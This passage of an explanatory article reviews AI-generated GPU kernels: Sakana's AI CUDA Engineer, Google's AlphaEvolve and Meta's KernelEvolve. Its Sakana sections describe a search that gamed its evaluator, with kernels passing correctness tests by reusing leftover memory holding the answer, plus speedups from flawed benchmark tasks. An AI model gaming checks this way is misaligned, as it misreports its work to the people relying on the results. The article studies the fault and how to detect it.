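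### Claims in the announcement and the paper

The announcement spoke of speedups "as high as" 10 to 100x over both ordinary and compiled PyTorch, according to a passage quoted in Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper's overall results were much more modest:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks at least as fast as PyTorch eager | 63 | 93 | 30 | 186 |
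| Median speedup on those tasks | 1.52x | 1.63x | 1.42x | 1.52x |
| Median speedup over eager, including failures | 1.13x | 1.54x | 1.29x | 1.34x |
| Tasks at least as fast as torch.compile | 69 | 61 | 19 | 149 |
| Median speedup over torch.compile, including failures | 2.53x | 1.45x | 0.92x | 1.49x |

The 1.52x median excludes the 64 tasks on which the system did worse than PyTorch eager. Of the 11 kernels highlighted in the paper's tables, four were more than 10x faster than eager, including three that were more than 50x faster. So the announcement described a few extreme results.

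A more typical result was the kernel for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, which had a speedup of about 1.4x. The generated program still calls PyTorch's own convolutions, which do most of the arithmetic. The search's main improvement was fusing an addition with the ReLU that follows it.

Lange and colleagues had tested only the forward pass, in which a model computes its output. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. Some news reports nevertheless described the claim as a speedup of AI training.

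### What outside users found

Sakana had published its kernels, so anyone with a suitable GPU could run them. An X user called main_horse did, and found that some could pass the correctness test without computing the answer.

Sakana had advertised a speedup of about 150x for one kernel, but when users timed it again, it took about three times as long as PyTorch. The kernel also passed the correctness test only if the PyTorch version had run first, though a correct kernel gives the same answer in either order.

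Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer called Sakana's code "wrong in [a] subtle way". Beyer also noted that Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got very different results, which he thought should have alerted the researchers.

### How unfinished work passed the test

The fault came from the way PyTorch manages GPU memory. When a program no longer needs a block of memory, PyTorch marks the block as free but does not erase it. The next operation that asks for the same amount may receive that block with the old numbers still in it. This is normally harmless, because a correct kernel overwrites every number in its output. In the evaluator, however, it allowed the following sequence:

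1. The PyTorch version runs and leaves a copy of the right answer in a block of memory, which PyTorch then frees.
2. The new kernel asks for space for its output and receives the same block.
3. The kernel computes only part of the answer, or none of it, and stops.
4. The evaluator reads the block, finds the right answer and marks the kernel correct. The kernel's time is very short because it did so little.

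The evaluator also needs the reference answer for the comparison, so the freed block has to hold a second copy. Such a copy can easily arise, for example when a PyTorch program multiplies two lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. The program computes the full product, then makes a new matrix with everything above the diagonal set to zero. The product already has zeros there, so both matrices hold the final answer. PyTorch frees the first one as soon as the program has finished with it.

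This also explains why the order mattered. If the new kernel runs first, its output block contains unrelated numbers, and the test fails.

### Simple checks that would have caught it

The easiest way to check the speedups is to compare them with the hardware's limits, which requires no new experiment. Lange and colleagues list multiplication of lower triangular matrices among the operations with strong speedups. An H100 running at 80% of its peak rate takes about 2.6 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A kernel 150x faster would take 0.017 milliseconds. Skipping the zeros leaves about a sixth of the multiplications, but even at the H100's peak rate these would take 0.34 milliseconds, 20 times the claimed time. Writing the output to main memory would alone take 0.02 milliseconds, which is also longer than the claimed time.

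It is nearly as easy to run the new kernel first, before PyTorch has computed an answer that the kernel could reuse.

The evaluator can also overwrite the freed memory before each test, preferably with NaN ("not a number"), a special value that fails any comparison with an ordinary number. Zeros would work less well because nearly half of a triangular matrix is zeros, so a kernel that skipped that half would still look correct there.

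Finally, the researchers could have timed each of their best kernels again in a fresh process. If a kernel is 150x faster in one run and 3x slower in another, something is wrong with it, even if the cause is unknown.

METR had run into the same problem before Sakana's announcement. In its February 14 report, METR described inspecting its agent's solutions by hand and removing one that was "way too fast". METR believed that the kernel had received the memory that the reference solution had used, which still contained the answer.

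### Sakana's apology and first correction

On February 22, Sakana thanked main_horse and confirmed the memory fault. It said the system had also exploited flaws in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had tightened its correctness tests and timing, promised a revised paper and wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers." *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page of Japanese notes on Scrapbox, reproduces the full statement.

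Sakana chief executive David Ha told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated". According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated" to speed*, he said preliminary results pointed to gains of 10% to 100%, or about 1.1x to 2x.

In an amended version of the paper, still dated February 20, Lange and colleagues say the memory fault affected a small percentage of cases. Sakana had written of "a number of cases" in its statement, and neither the paper nor the statement gives a count. The amended version still reports the median speedup of 1.52x and the speedups above 50x.

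### robust-kbench

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the full revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September. It introduced a set of tests called robust-kbench, which runs each kernel with several sets of initial weights and several input sizes, so a kernel that works in only one case should fail. Robust-kbench measures running time in more than one way and can test the backward pass as well as the forward pass. Its tasks come from ResNet-18, Meta's Llama language models and a small classifier for handwritten digits.

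The revised system also requires a translated kernel to match PyTorch to within 0.00001. The Stanford search's tolerance was a thousand times looser, which let a 16-bit kernel pass a 32-bit task.

Another addition is a set of three language-model checkers that read each kernel before it runs. One looks for compilation errors, one for faulty memory access and one for wrong arithmetic. In each round, the models write eight kernels, and the four that the checkers rate best go on to the GPU. This saves time because compiling a kernel takes at least a minute. With the checkers, the share of valid kernels rose from 55–70% to 80–85% on forward passes.

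The checkers were 82% accurate for compilation, 80% for memory access and 73% for arithmetic, on test sets in which half the kernels were correct and guessing would score 50%. The checkers are useful for discarding bad candidates but too unreliable to confirm that a kernel is correct, so the system still tests the remaining kernels on the GPU.

On the new tasks, the best kernels ran up to 2.5x faster than PyTorch eager in the forward pass, with smaller gains in the backward pass. Lange and colleagues also tried some of the kernels on input sizes that the search had not used. A kernel for part of ResNet kept its speedup, but kernels for LayerNorm and for a layer of the digit classifier lost some of theirs. The system tests correctness at several sizes, but the search times each kernel at only one.

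### Flawed tasks

The revised paper also examines KernelBench's own tasks, some of which Lange and colleagues considered flawed. The new system's average speedup was 3.13x on the 200 tasks in the first two levels, but 1.49x when they left out those they considered flawed.

They excluded a task for any of these reasons:

- All the correct outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros would pass.
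- The output hardly changes when the inputs or the weights change.
- The output is nearly uniform along one of its dimensions.
- The PyTorch code is wasteful or includes steps that have no effect on the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, made this judgment.

The filter excluded 88 of the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2, with 19 from Level 1 and 69 from Level 2. METR had removed 45 tasks across all three levels. Most of the 88 were excluded only because the language model judged their code wasteful, so the filter may have removed some reasonable tasks too.

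A kernel for one excluded task can be correct and still meaningless as a benchmark result, because the task's output is the same for every input. The PyTorch code performs a convolution, averages the result over all channels, adds a bias and applies softmax across the channels. Averaging leaves only one channel, so softmax always gives 1. The last two steps apply a fixed function and multiply by a constant.

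The generated kernel writes that constant, with a comment in its code that the softmax of a single value is always 1. The program also contains the convolution but never uses the result, so the compiler can remove it. The kernel was 123.6x faster than PyTorch eager, and none of the checks for the memory fault would have rejected it, because its answer is right. But the speedup has no practical use, because the calculation's output doesn't depend on its input.

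The new system's kernel for multiplying by a diagonal matrix was 51.2x faster than PyTorch, again because the PyTorch code multiplies by all the zeros. If 3.13x is a simple average over the 200 tasks, these two kernels account for almost 0.9 of the 3.13.

### Which original results still stand

Six of the eight kernels that the original paper's tables highlight in Levels 1 and 2 belong to tasks that the researchers later excluded:

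| Operation | Speedup over eager | Speedup over torch.compile | Reason for later exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by a diagonal matrix | 56.8x | 58.3x | Wasteful PyTorch code |
| Cosine similarity loss | 7.0x | 5.5x | Output hardly varies |
| 3D convolution, GroupNorm and mean | 84.7x | 73.6x | Output hardly varies |
| Transposed 3D convolution, mean, softmax and tanh | 84.0x | 65.8x | Output hardly varies; wasteful code |
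| Matrix multiplication, sum, maximum and pooling | 21.1x | 14.0x | Wasteful PyTorch code |
| Matrix multiplication, dropout, mean and softmax | 7.2x | 13.5x | Output hardly varies; wasteful code |
| Cross-entropy loss | 5.2x | 5.2x | Not excluded |
| LayerNorm | 7.8x | 0.7x | Not excluded |

All the highlighted results above 10x are in the excluded group. Of the two that remain, the LayerNorm kernel is slower than torch.compile.

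The cross-entropy result is doubtful because the original timings are inconsistent. The paper gives each kernel's speedup over PyTorch eager and over torch.compile. Dividing the first by the second shows how much longer eager took than torch.compile, which should not depend on the new kernel. The first translated kernel's speedups were 8.97x and 2.45x, which imply that eager took 3.7 times as long. The optimized kernel's speedups were 5.16x and 5.17x, which imply that the two took about the same time. At least one baseline must have changed between measurements. The speedup over eager also fell during an optimization that was supposed to raise it.

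The median of 1.52x is less sensitive to such errors because a few absurdly fast kernels barely change it. The revised average of 1.49x is close to this median but does not confirm it, because the revised experiment used newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and left out Level 3 and the flawed tasks. Sakana does not appear to have published a new count for the original 186 successes.

Even without the false speedups, the system could translate most KernelBench tasks into working CUDA and probably made many of them modestly faster than PyTorch eager. METR had reported roughly the same result the week before. Lange and colleagues reported that ordinary matrix multiplication was hard to speed up and that the models often failed to use the tensor cores properly. Sakana AI has since replaced the original announcement on its website with the abstract of the revised paper.

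### The evaluator, the search or the researchers?

The evaluator was at fault because it marked unfinished work as correct, but the AI researcher Shane Gu blamed Sakana for announcing the results without even basic tests. Another user on X, Kyo Takano, defended the company, saying he thought an unexpected behavior of the kernels had let the earlier answer pass and that nobody could have detected the problem except in hindsight. Scrapbox records both views.

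Takano is probably right that Sakana did not intend to mislead anyone. The company published the code that exposed the error, and METR's evaluator had the same weakness. But METR found the problem before publishing, because somebody examined a result that looked too fast. Lange and colleagues cite METR's report in the amended paper and say that they checked their top kernels for accuracy and exploitative code. Those checks missed a kernel whose advertised speed seemed far too high to be plausible, so the researchers' checking was mostly to blame.

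The search made the fault much more damaging. When a kernel inherited its answer, the system would show it to the language models as the best example so far. The models could then copy the defect into the next kernels, and it could spread to other tasks through the archive.

Both Ha and Import AI described the system as cheating. Its behavior fits the definition of reward hacking, which does not require intent, but there is no good evidence that a model set out to deceive the evaluator. CUDA programs normally reserve memory without clearing it. The published description of the prompts mentions PyTorch code, earlier kernels, error messages and profiles, but not the evaluator's code. To deceive the evaluator deliberately, a model would have had to guess the order in which it ran the two versions and how PyTorch would reuse the memory. A simpler explanation is that a model introduced the bug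 by accident and the system then selected the kernel for its measured speed.

The softmax kernel, by contrast, contains a comment showing that the model had worked out the shortcut. But the comment described the shortcut openly, and the simplification is mathematically valid. A human programmer asked to speed up the same code might well have done the same, or questioned why the code was there. Records of the models' reasoning while they wrote the memory-exploiting kernels would be better evidence about intent, but Sakana does not appear to have published any.

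## Gemini speeds up its own training, May 2025

Three months after Sakana's apology, Google DeepMind reported a faster kernel for training its Gemini models, which reduced training time by about 1%. DeepMind improved the kernel using AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models propose the code, so Gemini helped speed up its own training. The search changed only how the kernel splits a matrix multiplication into tiles and left its arithmetic unchanged, so it could not have produced Sakana's kind of false speedup.

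### Choosing a tile size

Suppose a chip multiplies a matrix of 2 rows and 4 columns by one of 4 rows and 8 columns. The product has 2 rows and 8 columns, so it has 16 entries. If the chip computes each entry separately, it reads 4 numbers from the first matrix and 4 from the second for every entry, a total of 128 reads from main memory.

If the chip works in tiles of 2 by 4 entries, it reads two rows of the first matrix (8 numbers) and four columns of the second (16 numbers) for each tile, and uses them for all eight entries. Two tiles cover the product, so the total falls to 48 reads.

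A 4 by 2 tile also holds eight entries but does worse here. The product has only two rows, so half of each tile is empty, and the chip needs four tiles and 64 reads. For a product with 8 rows and 2 columns, the 4 by 2 tiles do better, needing 48 reads while the 2 by 4 tiles need 64.

An autotuner would time both tiles for each new product. A heuristic for this example could be one line of code that picks the wide tile when the product has more columns than rows and the tall one otherwise. Real tiling rules are much harder to write. The rule for Gemini's kernel sets three numbers, because the kernel also splits the dimension that the two matrices share. According to Novikov and colleagues, the best choice depends on which shapes the TPU's multiplication unit handles well, how much memory the TPU has, how much of that memory the surrounding operations need, which extra operations the kernel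 fuses, and details of the compiler.

A good rule is more useful than the best tile for one shape because researchers keep changing the shapes. A wider layer or a larger batch changes the matrix shapes, and an autotuner has to run again before the new version reaches full speed. A rule gives a tile immediately, even for shapes that nobody has timed, but experts have had to write these rules by hand.

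### The experiment on Gemini's kernel

Gemini runs on JAX, Google's framework for numerical programs, and engineers write custom kernels in a JAX extension called Pallas. Novikov and colleagues picked an important matrix multiplication kernel and had AlphaEvolve rewrite the rule that sets its tile sizes. They automatically collected input shapes from the kernel's users. They used half of the shapes in the search, where the evaluator timed each candidate rule on real TPUs, and kept the other half to test whether the finished rule also worked on shapes outside the search.

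This evaluator is hard to cheat because a candidate only supplies tile sizes. The kernel still does the same multiplication, so a candidate can't skip work or return a stored answer. A candidate could still work well only on the shapes used in the search, so the second half is needed to test it on other shapes. However, both halves came from the same users, so the test shows little about how the rule would do on a very different model or a new generation of TPUs.

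The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. Google has put the new rule into production. The baseline was strong, as it was for the scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. But Novikov and colleagues printed the scheduling rule in full and did not print the kernel rule. They also don't give a separate result for the shapes kept out of the search or say whether the average gives more weight to the shapes Gemini uses most.

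The two accounts of the result differ on how much work it saved. According to the white paper, AlphaEvolve replaced "several months" of engineering with days of automated experiments. In the announcement on DeepMind's website, Novikov and colleagues wrote that it replaced "weeks" of expert effort. Neither account explains its estimate or reports how many TPUs the search used.

### What 23% and 1% imply

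Together, the two percentages show roughly how much of Gemini's training time the kernel took. If 23% faster means a speedup of 1.23x, the kernel now needs 1/1.23 of its old time, or 81.3%, and saves 18.7%. For the whole run to get 1% shorter, the kernel's original share f must satisfy:

f × 0.187 = 0.01, so f ≈ 0.053

So the kernel took about 5.3% of training time. If 23% instead means that the kernel takes 23% less time, its share was 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. Reducing the kernel's time to zero would have shortened the training run by only about 5%.

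These estimates are rough because the 1% is rounded. Assuming a 1.23x speedup, a true saving of 0.5% or 1.5% would put the kernel's share of training time at 2.7% or 8%. The calculation also assumes that the kernel did not run at the same time as other work, such as exchanging data between chips. Novikov and colleagues call the 1% a "corresponding" reduction, so they may have calculated it from the kernel's share of training time instead of comparing whole training runs.

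A share of about 5% is low, given that matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a large model. Most of Gemini's multiplications probably run through other kernels or compiler-generated code.

A 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by a day. If the run cost $100 million, the rule would save about $1 million each time, a good return on a few days of experiments. In the white paper's abstract, Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve accelerated the training of the language model underpinning it. The models that did the searching had already finished training, though, so only later models train faster. Further work on the same kernel could save at most another 4% or so. The engineering time saved may matter more than the computing time, since every new generation of chips needs new tiling rules.

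### Rewriting compiled attention code

AlphaEvolve also worked on inference. XLA, Google's compiler for AI models, translates a program into a series of intermediate representations, each closer to the instructions that the chip runs. Engineers read these to find bugs but don't normally edit them. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the compiled code for the FlashAttention kernel and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The code was for one configuration of a model that Google runs on GPUs at large scale.

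Unlike a change of tile size, these edits could make the answer wrong, so the evaluator compared every version with the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. This was a stronger check than in most of the earlier kernel experiments, which relied mainly on random inputs.

AlphaEvolve made the kernel 32% faster and the surrounding steps 15% faster. The Stanford search published the same month produced a very slow attention kernel, but its models had to write one from plain PyTorch code, while AlphaEvolve started from code that experts and a compiler had already optimized.

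Novikov and colleagues do not report how much faster the model answered users. If the attention code, including the surrounding steps, took a fifth of inference time and became 1.25x faster as a whole, inference would take 4% less time. The real saving could be well above or below that, because neither the attention code's share of inference time nor its combined speedup is public.

The announcement gives the result as "up to" 32.5%. It doesn't mention that this figure applies to a single configuration, or include the 15%. Neither account claims that Google has put the new code into production. The white paper only raises the possibility of building such improvements into compilers.

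### A circuit in the TPU

Chip designers describe circuits in a language such as Verilog, and programs called synthesis tools turn the description into logic gates. AlphaEvolve's task was to reduce the area and power of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. Engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite of the code that removed unnecessary bits.

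Some of the bits in a circuit can be unnecessary. For example, a circuit that adds four 8-bit numbers needs only 10 bits for the result, because each number is at most 255 and the sum is at most 1,020. If the designer allowed 12 bits, two of them would always be zero, and the wires and gates that carry them could be removed.

TPU designers confirmed that the new circuit still worked correctly, and Google included it in an upcoming TPU. But according to the white paper, the synthesis tools, which run later in the design process, independently found the same saving. The finished chip would probably have been just as small and efficient without AlphaEvolve. The benefit was finding the saving earlier, in code that engineers can read. The announcement does not mention the synthesis tools, and neither document gives figures for the area or power saved.

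In a May 2026 report on AlphaEvolve's impact, Novikov and colleagues wrote that Google was regularly using the system to design TPUs. They quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, as saying that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next TPU. This may be a different circuit from the one in the white paper. If it is the same one, "counterintuitive" is a strange word for removing unnecessary bits. The report gives no measurements that would show whether the two circuits are the same.

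### Evidence from outside Google

No outsider has reproduced the production figures. That would require the kernel, the collected shapes, Google's TPUs and Gemini's training code, most of which are private. Google Cloud repeated the 23% and 1% figures when it offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025, but the May 2026 report has no newer figure for Gemini's training.

Outsiders have had more success with the search method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. This makes it more believable that such a search can improve a tiling rule, but it doesn't test how much Google saved.

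The claim is also easier to believe because it is modest. A 1% saving is far below any hardware limit and is consistent with a 23% speedup of one kernel. Google would have had a practical reason to notice if the rule did not help, because its own engineers use the kernel. The exact figure is less certain, because a 1% difference between two training runs is easy to mismeasure.

### Compiler heuristics

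Google's researchers have published much more detail about AlphaEvolve's later work on compilers. Compilers contain many heuristics, including one for inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Inlining may shrink a program that calls the function from only one place, because the compiler can then delete the original, but inlining calls from 50 places creates 50 copies.

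*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite several such heuristics in LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler toolkit, and in XLA. After each proposal, the system rebuilt the compiler, compiled real programs with it and measured the result. LLVM checks whether it can legally inline a function before it applies the inlining heuristic, so a bad heuristic could produce a large or slow program but not an incorrect one.

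| Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inlining for size, one internal Google search program | LLVM's rule | 5.23% smaller |
| Inlining for speed, on the compiler clang | LLVM's rule | 0.61% faster |
| Register allocation, on a search workload | Human-written rule | 0.15% slower |
| Choosing among equivalent versions of an AI program in XLA | Human-written rules | 7% better |
| Splitting AI models across TPUs | Entries in a 2025 contest | Comparable to the top entries |

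The search for smaller programs took a day and a half. The resulting rule has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, though LLVM's rule also has to serve other goals such as speed. The new rule reduced the size of more than ten of Google's production programs by 8.79% on average. This is probably the source of the "nearly 9%" reduction in software's storage footprint given in the May 2026 report.

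Google already had a neural network that was almost as good, achieving 8.52% on the same programs. Google had trained the network about two years earlier and uses it in several products. Replacing it with the new rule would shrink an average program by only about 0.3%. The rule's main advantage is that engineers can read and maintain it like any other code.

Improving speed was harder because the measurements were noisy and every test meant running a large program. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), an earlier presentation by the same group, reported a rule that was 0.2% slower than LLVM's. In the later experiments, a search with Gemini 2.5 Pro started from a rule that never inlines anything and got no further than a rule 2.4% slower than LLVM's. Gemini 3 Pro, starting from the same rule, could not beat LLVM in about a week. It succeeded only when the researchers started it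 from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule, and it then found a rule 0.61% faster than LLVM's.

Much of the progress came from having the language model write only the rule's logic, while Vizier, Google's tool for tuning parameters, chose the numerical constants. For the size problem, this cut the share of candidates that didn't work from over 65% to 13%, and the search achieved a 5% reduction in about five hours. This fits Pelleriti and colleagues' findings on tuning constants.

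The two XLA results matter most for AI, but the evidence for them is the weakest. The 7% figure comes from a cost model, which estimates the resources a program will use without running it. The contest on splitting models across TPUs also scored entries by estimates, in that case of the resources needed for computing and for moving data between chips. In October 2025, the researchers said they had not yet tested either result end to end in XLA, and in the January paper they still called the results preliminary.

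### Code layout

A compiler also decides where to put each piece of code in a program's file. Processors keep recently used instructions in a small cache and run faster when code that runs together is stored together. Google's existing tool, Propeller, mostly rearranges code within one function at a time. In *AI-PROPELLER*, Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the Magellan method to find a layout rule that can also mix pieces of different functions.

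In clang, for example, one function frequently calls another. The two originally sat about 24 megabytes apart, and Propeller reduced that to 25 kilobytes. The new rule split off the pieces involved in the calls and placed them 0.2 kilobytes apart.

The rule made clang 1.6% faster than the best existing layout method did. When the researchers put each function's code back into one piece, the gain fell to about 0.3%, so most of it had come from mixing code from different functions.

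To measure such small gains during the search, the researchers fixed the processor's clock at 75% of its peak frequency, switched off features that make timings vary, and ran each candidate 10 times. Repeated runs then differed by only 0.02 to 0.04%.

The rule found for clang made no difference to Google Search, which has about 1.4 million functions. After Vizier chose new constants for the rule, Search ran 0.23% faster than it did with the layout method used in production. Mamatha Ananda and colleagues do not say that Google has deployed the rule. A heuristic can evidently need retuning for each program, much as an autotuner needs to run again for each matrix shape. Google's tiling rule may have the same weakness, because the held-out shapes used to test it came from the same users as the shapes used to find it.

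Search and clang both run on ordinary processors, so these results save computing in general but are not known to make AI training or inference more efficient.

### Other uses inside Google

The report of May 2026 describes AlphaEvolve as a core component of Google's infrastructure. Besides the TPU and compiler work, it lists two results that other teams obtained:

- In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding which data to remove from a cache. Novikov and colleagues say that such work had previously taken people months.
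- It improved the way Spanner, Google's distributed database, reorganizes stored data. This cut write amplification, the amount of data the system writes for each amount a user asks it to store, by 20%.

The report does not explain how Google measured either gain, and it gives no figure for how much faster the caches became. It is also unclear how much AI training or inference benefits, because Spanner serves many kinds of programs and the report does not specify which chips or systems use the new cache rules.

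*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes another use of AlphaEvolve on Google's AI chips, to optimize programs that compute on encrypted data without decrypting it.

### Customers' results

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers on July 9, 2026. The product announcement, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026), describes a system that searches for improvements to an algorithm the customer supplies. The customer also has to write the evaluator and runs it on its own machines. According to InfoQ (2026), this suits companies whose code is too sensitive to share.

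The launch came with a long list of customer statements, collected by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. These are the ones closest to AI training, inference and kernels, with figures from the May report where it is more specific:

| Customer | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna, a payments company | Training one of its largest models | Twice as fast, with better quality |
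| Schrödinger, a maker of chemistry software | Training and running models of the forces between atoms | About 4x faster |
| Pebble | Predicting how fast AI models will run on GPUs | 56% less error |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Writing kernels for the AMD GPUs in its Frontier supercomputer | No speedup given |

Klarna's doubled training speed is a far larger gain than Gemini's 1%, but the starting points were probably very different. Google's engineers had spent years optimizing Gemini's training, while neither announcement describes Klarna's original program. That program could have contained simple inefficiencies that a specialist would also have found.

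Klarna's model also improved in quality, and Klarna's engineers mention "deep architectural rewrites", which suggests that the search changed the model as well as speeding up the code. The engineers report throughput, the amount of data that a training program processes per second. When the model changes, doubling the throughput does not necessarily halve the time needed to reach the same quality. The announcements do not explain how Klarna measured quality.

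The search tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, an average of one every five minutes. Unless Klarna tested many at once, most candidates must have had a short trial instead of a full training run. According to *Rex Lin*, Google Cloud's speaker page for the data scientist who led the project, the program had to be deterministic, meaning that repeated runs give the same result. InfoQ describes the requirement as bit-exact reproducibility. This would have exposed a bug like Sakana's if the bug made the output depend on whatever happened to be in memory, but it can't show that the new model is better.

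Pebble's result is an improvement in prediction. NVIDIA's tool for choosing how to run a model on GPUs had used a correction factor of 0.8 for every workload, and AlphaEvolve found a more accurate formula. Better predictions can lead to better settings, but Pebble does not say how much faster its models became.

Oak Ridge's statements are more cautious. Its researchers built a loop that compiled and ran each candidate kernel on Frontier and checked its numerical accuracy. Oscar Hernandez Mendoza, a computer scientist at the laboratory, called the work "an encouraging first step".

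Customers write their own evaluators, so they also bear the risk of false speedups. Google asks for a deterministic program that compiles, tests and scores each candidate, but such a program can still fail to detect a kernel that skips part of the computation. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reports gains of 15 to 20% in their performance. Its engineers still control the benchmark, review the code and decide what to release.

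## AI-written kernels in production, 2025 and 2026

Google's tiling rule serves one kernel on one family of chips, and a bad choice of tile can't change the kernel's output. Meta needs thousands of kernels for chips from several makers, and its KernelEvolve system uses language models to write them from scratch. Meta's engineers described the system in a paper in January, *KernelEvolve* (2026), and reported gains for two whole models in a blog post in April, Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026).

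### Why Meta needs so many kernels

Meta ranks ads with more than 1,500 models, which run on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and Meta's own AI chip, MTIA. Each type of chip needs its own kernels, and each new generation of a chip often needs new ones too. According to *KernelEvolve*, an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize a kernel for one platform, and new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months. Meta has over 8,000 kernels in Triton alone.

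Chip makers supply good kernels for common operations such as matrix multiplication. But Meta's ads models also use more than 200 operations to prepare their input data, and many of these are too specialized for chip makers' libraries. One of them, MapId, replaces each ID number with its position in a sorted list. If the list is 100, 200, 300, 300 becomes 3, and a number not in the list, such as 999, becomes 0. An older MTIA chip, the v2i, had no kernels for five of the basic PyTorch operations used in MapId.

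A missing kernel can do more harm than a slow one, because data preparation then has to run on separate CPU servers. In one of Meta's tests, 99% of requests finished within 61 milliseconds without such servers and within 97 milliseconds with them. Network delay accounted for about 10 to 20 milliseconds of the total.

### How the search works

An engineer specifies the operation, the chip and a performance goal. KernelEvolve then works through a tree search:

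1. A language model writes several independent first drafts. Meta can use Claude 4.5, GPT-5 or its own models.
2. The evaluator compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and times it. The score is torch.compile's running time divided by the kernel's, or zero if the kernel fails.
3. Profilers measure how the kernel uses the chip. A language model turns these measurements into a short report on what is slowing the kernel down.
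4. The search picks a promising kernel from the tree, looks up documents relevant to the report and asks the language model for a new version.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the kernel reaches the goal, progress stalls or the budget runs out.

The profiling matters because running time alone doesn't show why a kernel is slow. For example, if a kernel on an H100 uses only 30% of the threads that the chip could keep active, the report might show that each thread uses too many registers and recommend recalculating some values instead of storing them. If memory traffic limits the kernel's speed, the system looks up documents about the chip's memory.

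These documents come from a store of more than 100 files. Some give general advice on writing Triton, and others set rules, including a ban on wrapping existing library code and presenting it as a new kernel. The largest group describes the hardware. These descriptions are essential for MTIA because its design is proprietary, so public language models have had no MTIA code to learn from. Without them, the models write ordinary GPU code that fails to compile or gives wrong answers. The descriptions also allow a model to use features such as MTIA's special unit for looking up the values of common functions. The system also saves successful techniques for later searches.

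One search, for a one-dimensional convolution on the H100, ran for 300 steps. The published scores imply that the kernel's running time fell from about 0.5 milliseconds in the early drafts to 0.15.

### The 480 correctness tests

Meta tested whether KernelEvolve could cover a new chip's basic needs by having it write kernels for 160 standard PyTorch operations on each of three chips, the NVIDIA H100, the AMD MI350 and the MTIA v3. All 480 combinations passed. This is useful evidence for MTIA in particular, but most of the operations are simple, such as addition, division and cosine.

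A kernel could also pass without being fast. In the search histories Meta published for six operations, the cosine kernel ended up about 3x faster than PyTorch's, two others stayed close to PyTorch's speed, and an addition kernel reached only 0.70x PyTorch's speed after 50 steps.

The two accounts differ on how strict the tests were. Meta's blog post describes the check as "bitwise accuracy", which would mean identical outputs. The paper describes a comparison with a tolerance for rounding, which is more plausible because correct kernels can round differently. Both accounts report a 100% pass rate on KernelBench's 250 tasks. The blog post adds that every kernel was faster than PyTorch's, while the paper presents the pass rate as a correctness result.

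### Where the 17x comes from

Meta's headline figure for single kernels is a speedup of "up to 17 times" over PyTorch. It belongs to one kernel on MTIA, which computes the backward pass of RMSNorm, an operation that rescales a group of numbers to a standard size. Other headline speedups range from 1.25x to 9.8x, and several of them shrink under different conditions:

| Operation | Headline speedup | Where it applies | Elsewhere |
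|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional convolution | 6.5x | MTIA v3 | 2.3x on the H100 |
| MapId | 4.1x | MTIA v2i, batch of 50,000 | 0.8x on MTIA v3, same batch |
| Shortening users' event histories | 9.8x | Histories already short enough | 1.4x to 2.0x when several features need shortening |
| Feed-forward block in an ads model | 2.5x | Small batches | 1.2x to 1.4x at large batches, including the usual production size |

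The convolution kernel's speedup depends heavily on the baseline. On an H100, programmers can speed up PyTorch's version by presenting the data as a two-dimensional image, because NVIDIA has optimized that case heavily. KernelEvolve's kernel is only 1.62x faster than this workaround. On MTIA v3, it is 4.71x faster than the workaround, probably because PyTorch has had much less tuning for that chip. The same may be true of RMSNorm, so the 17x speedup is not necessarily a gain over an expert's best kernel.

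The 9.8x speedup for event histories comes from a case where the kernel only has to detect that there is nothing to remove. The new kernel also processes all features together, instead of one at a time as the old code did. In Meta's end-to-end production benchmark, the speedup was 2x.

Meta keeps the old code for cases where the new kernel is slower. The convolution kernel takes about twice as long as the two-dimensional workaround on one large shape for which Meta had not optimized it. The serving software can choose the faster version for each input size, so a specialized kernel doesn't have to be fast at every size.

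### How a 17x kernel and a 60% gain fit together

Meta reports that KernelEvolve raised the inference throughput (requests handled per second) of its Andromeda ads model on NVIDIA GPUs by more than 60%. The baseline already used torch.compile and vendor libraries, so it was much stronger than plain PyTorch. On Meta's MTIA chips, KernelEvolve raised the training throughput of another ads model by more than 25%.

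The 17x kernel and the 60% gain come from different chips, and the kernel is for training while the gain is for inference. But the two figures would be compatible even in a single model. A 60% rise in throughput is a speedup of 1.6x, so each request takes 37.5% less time. By Amdahl's law, if the new kernels were s times faster, the work they replaced must have taken this share of the original time:

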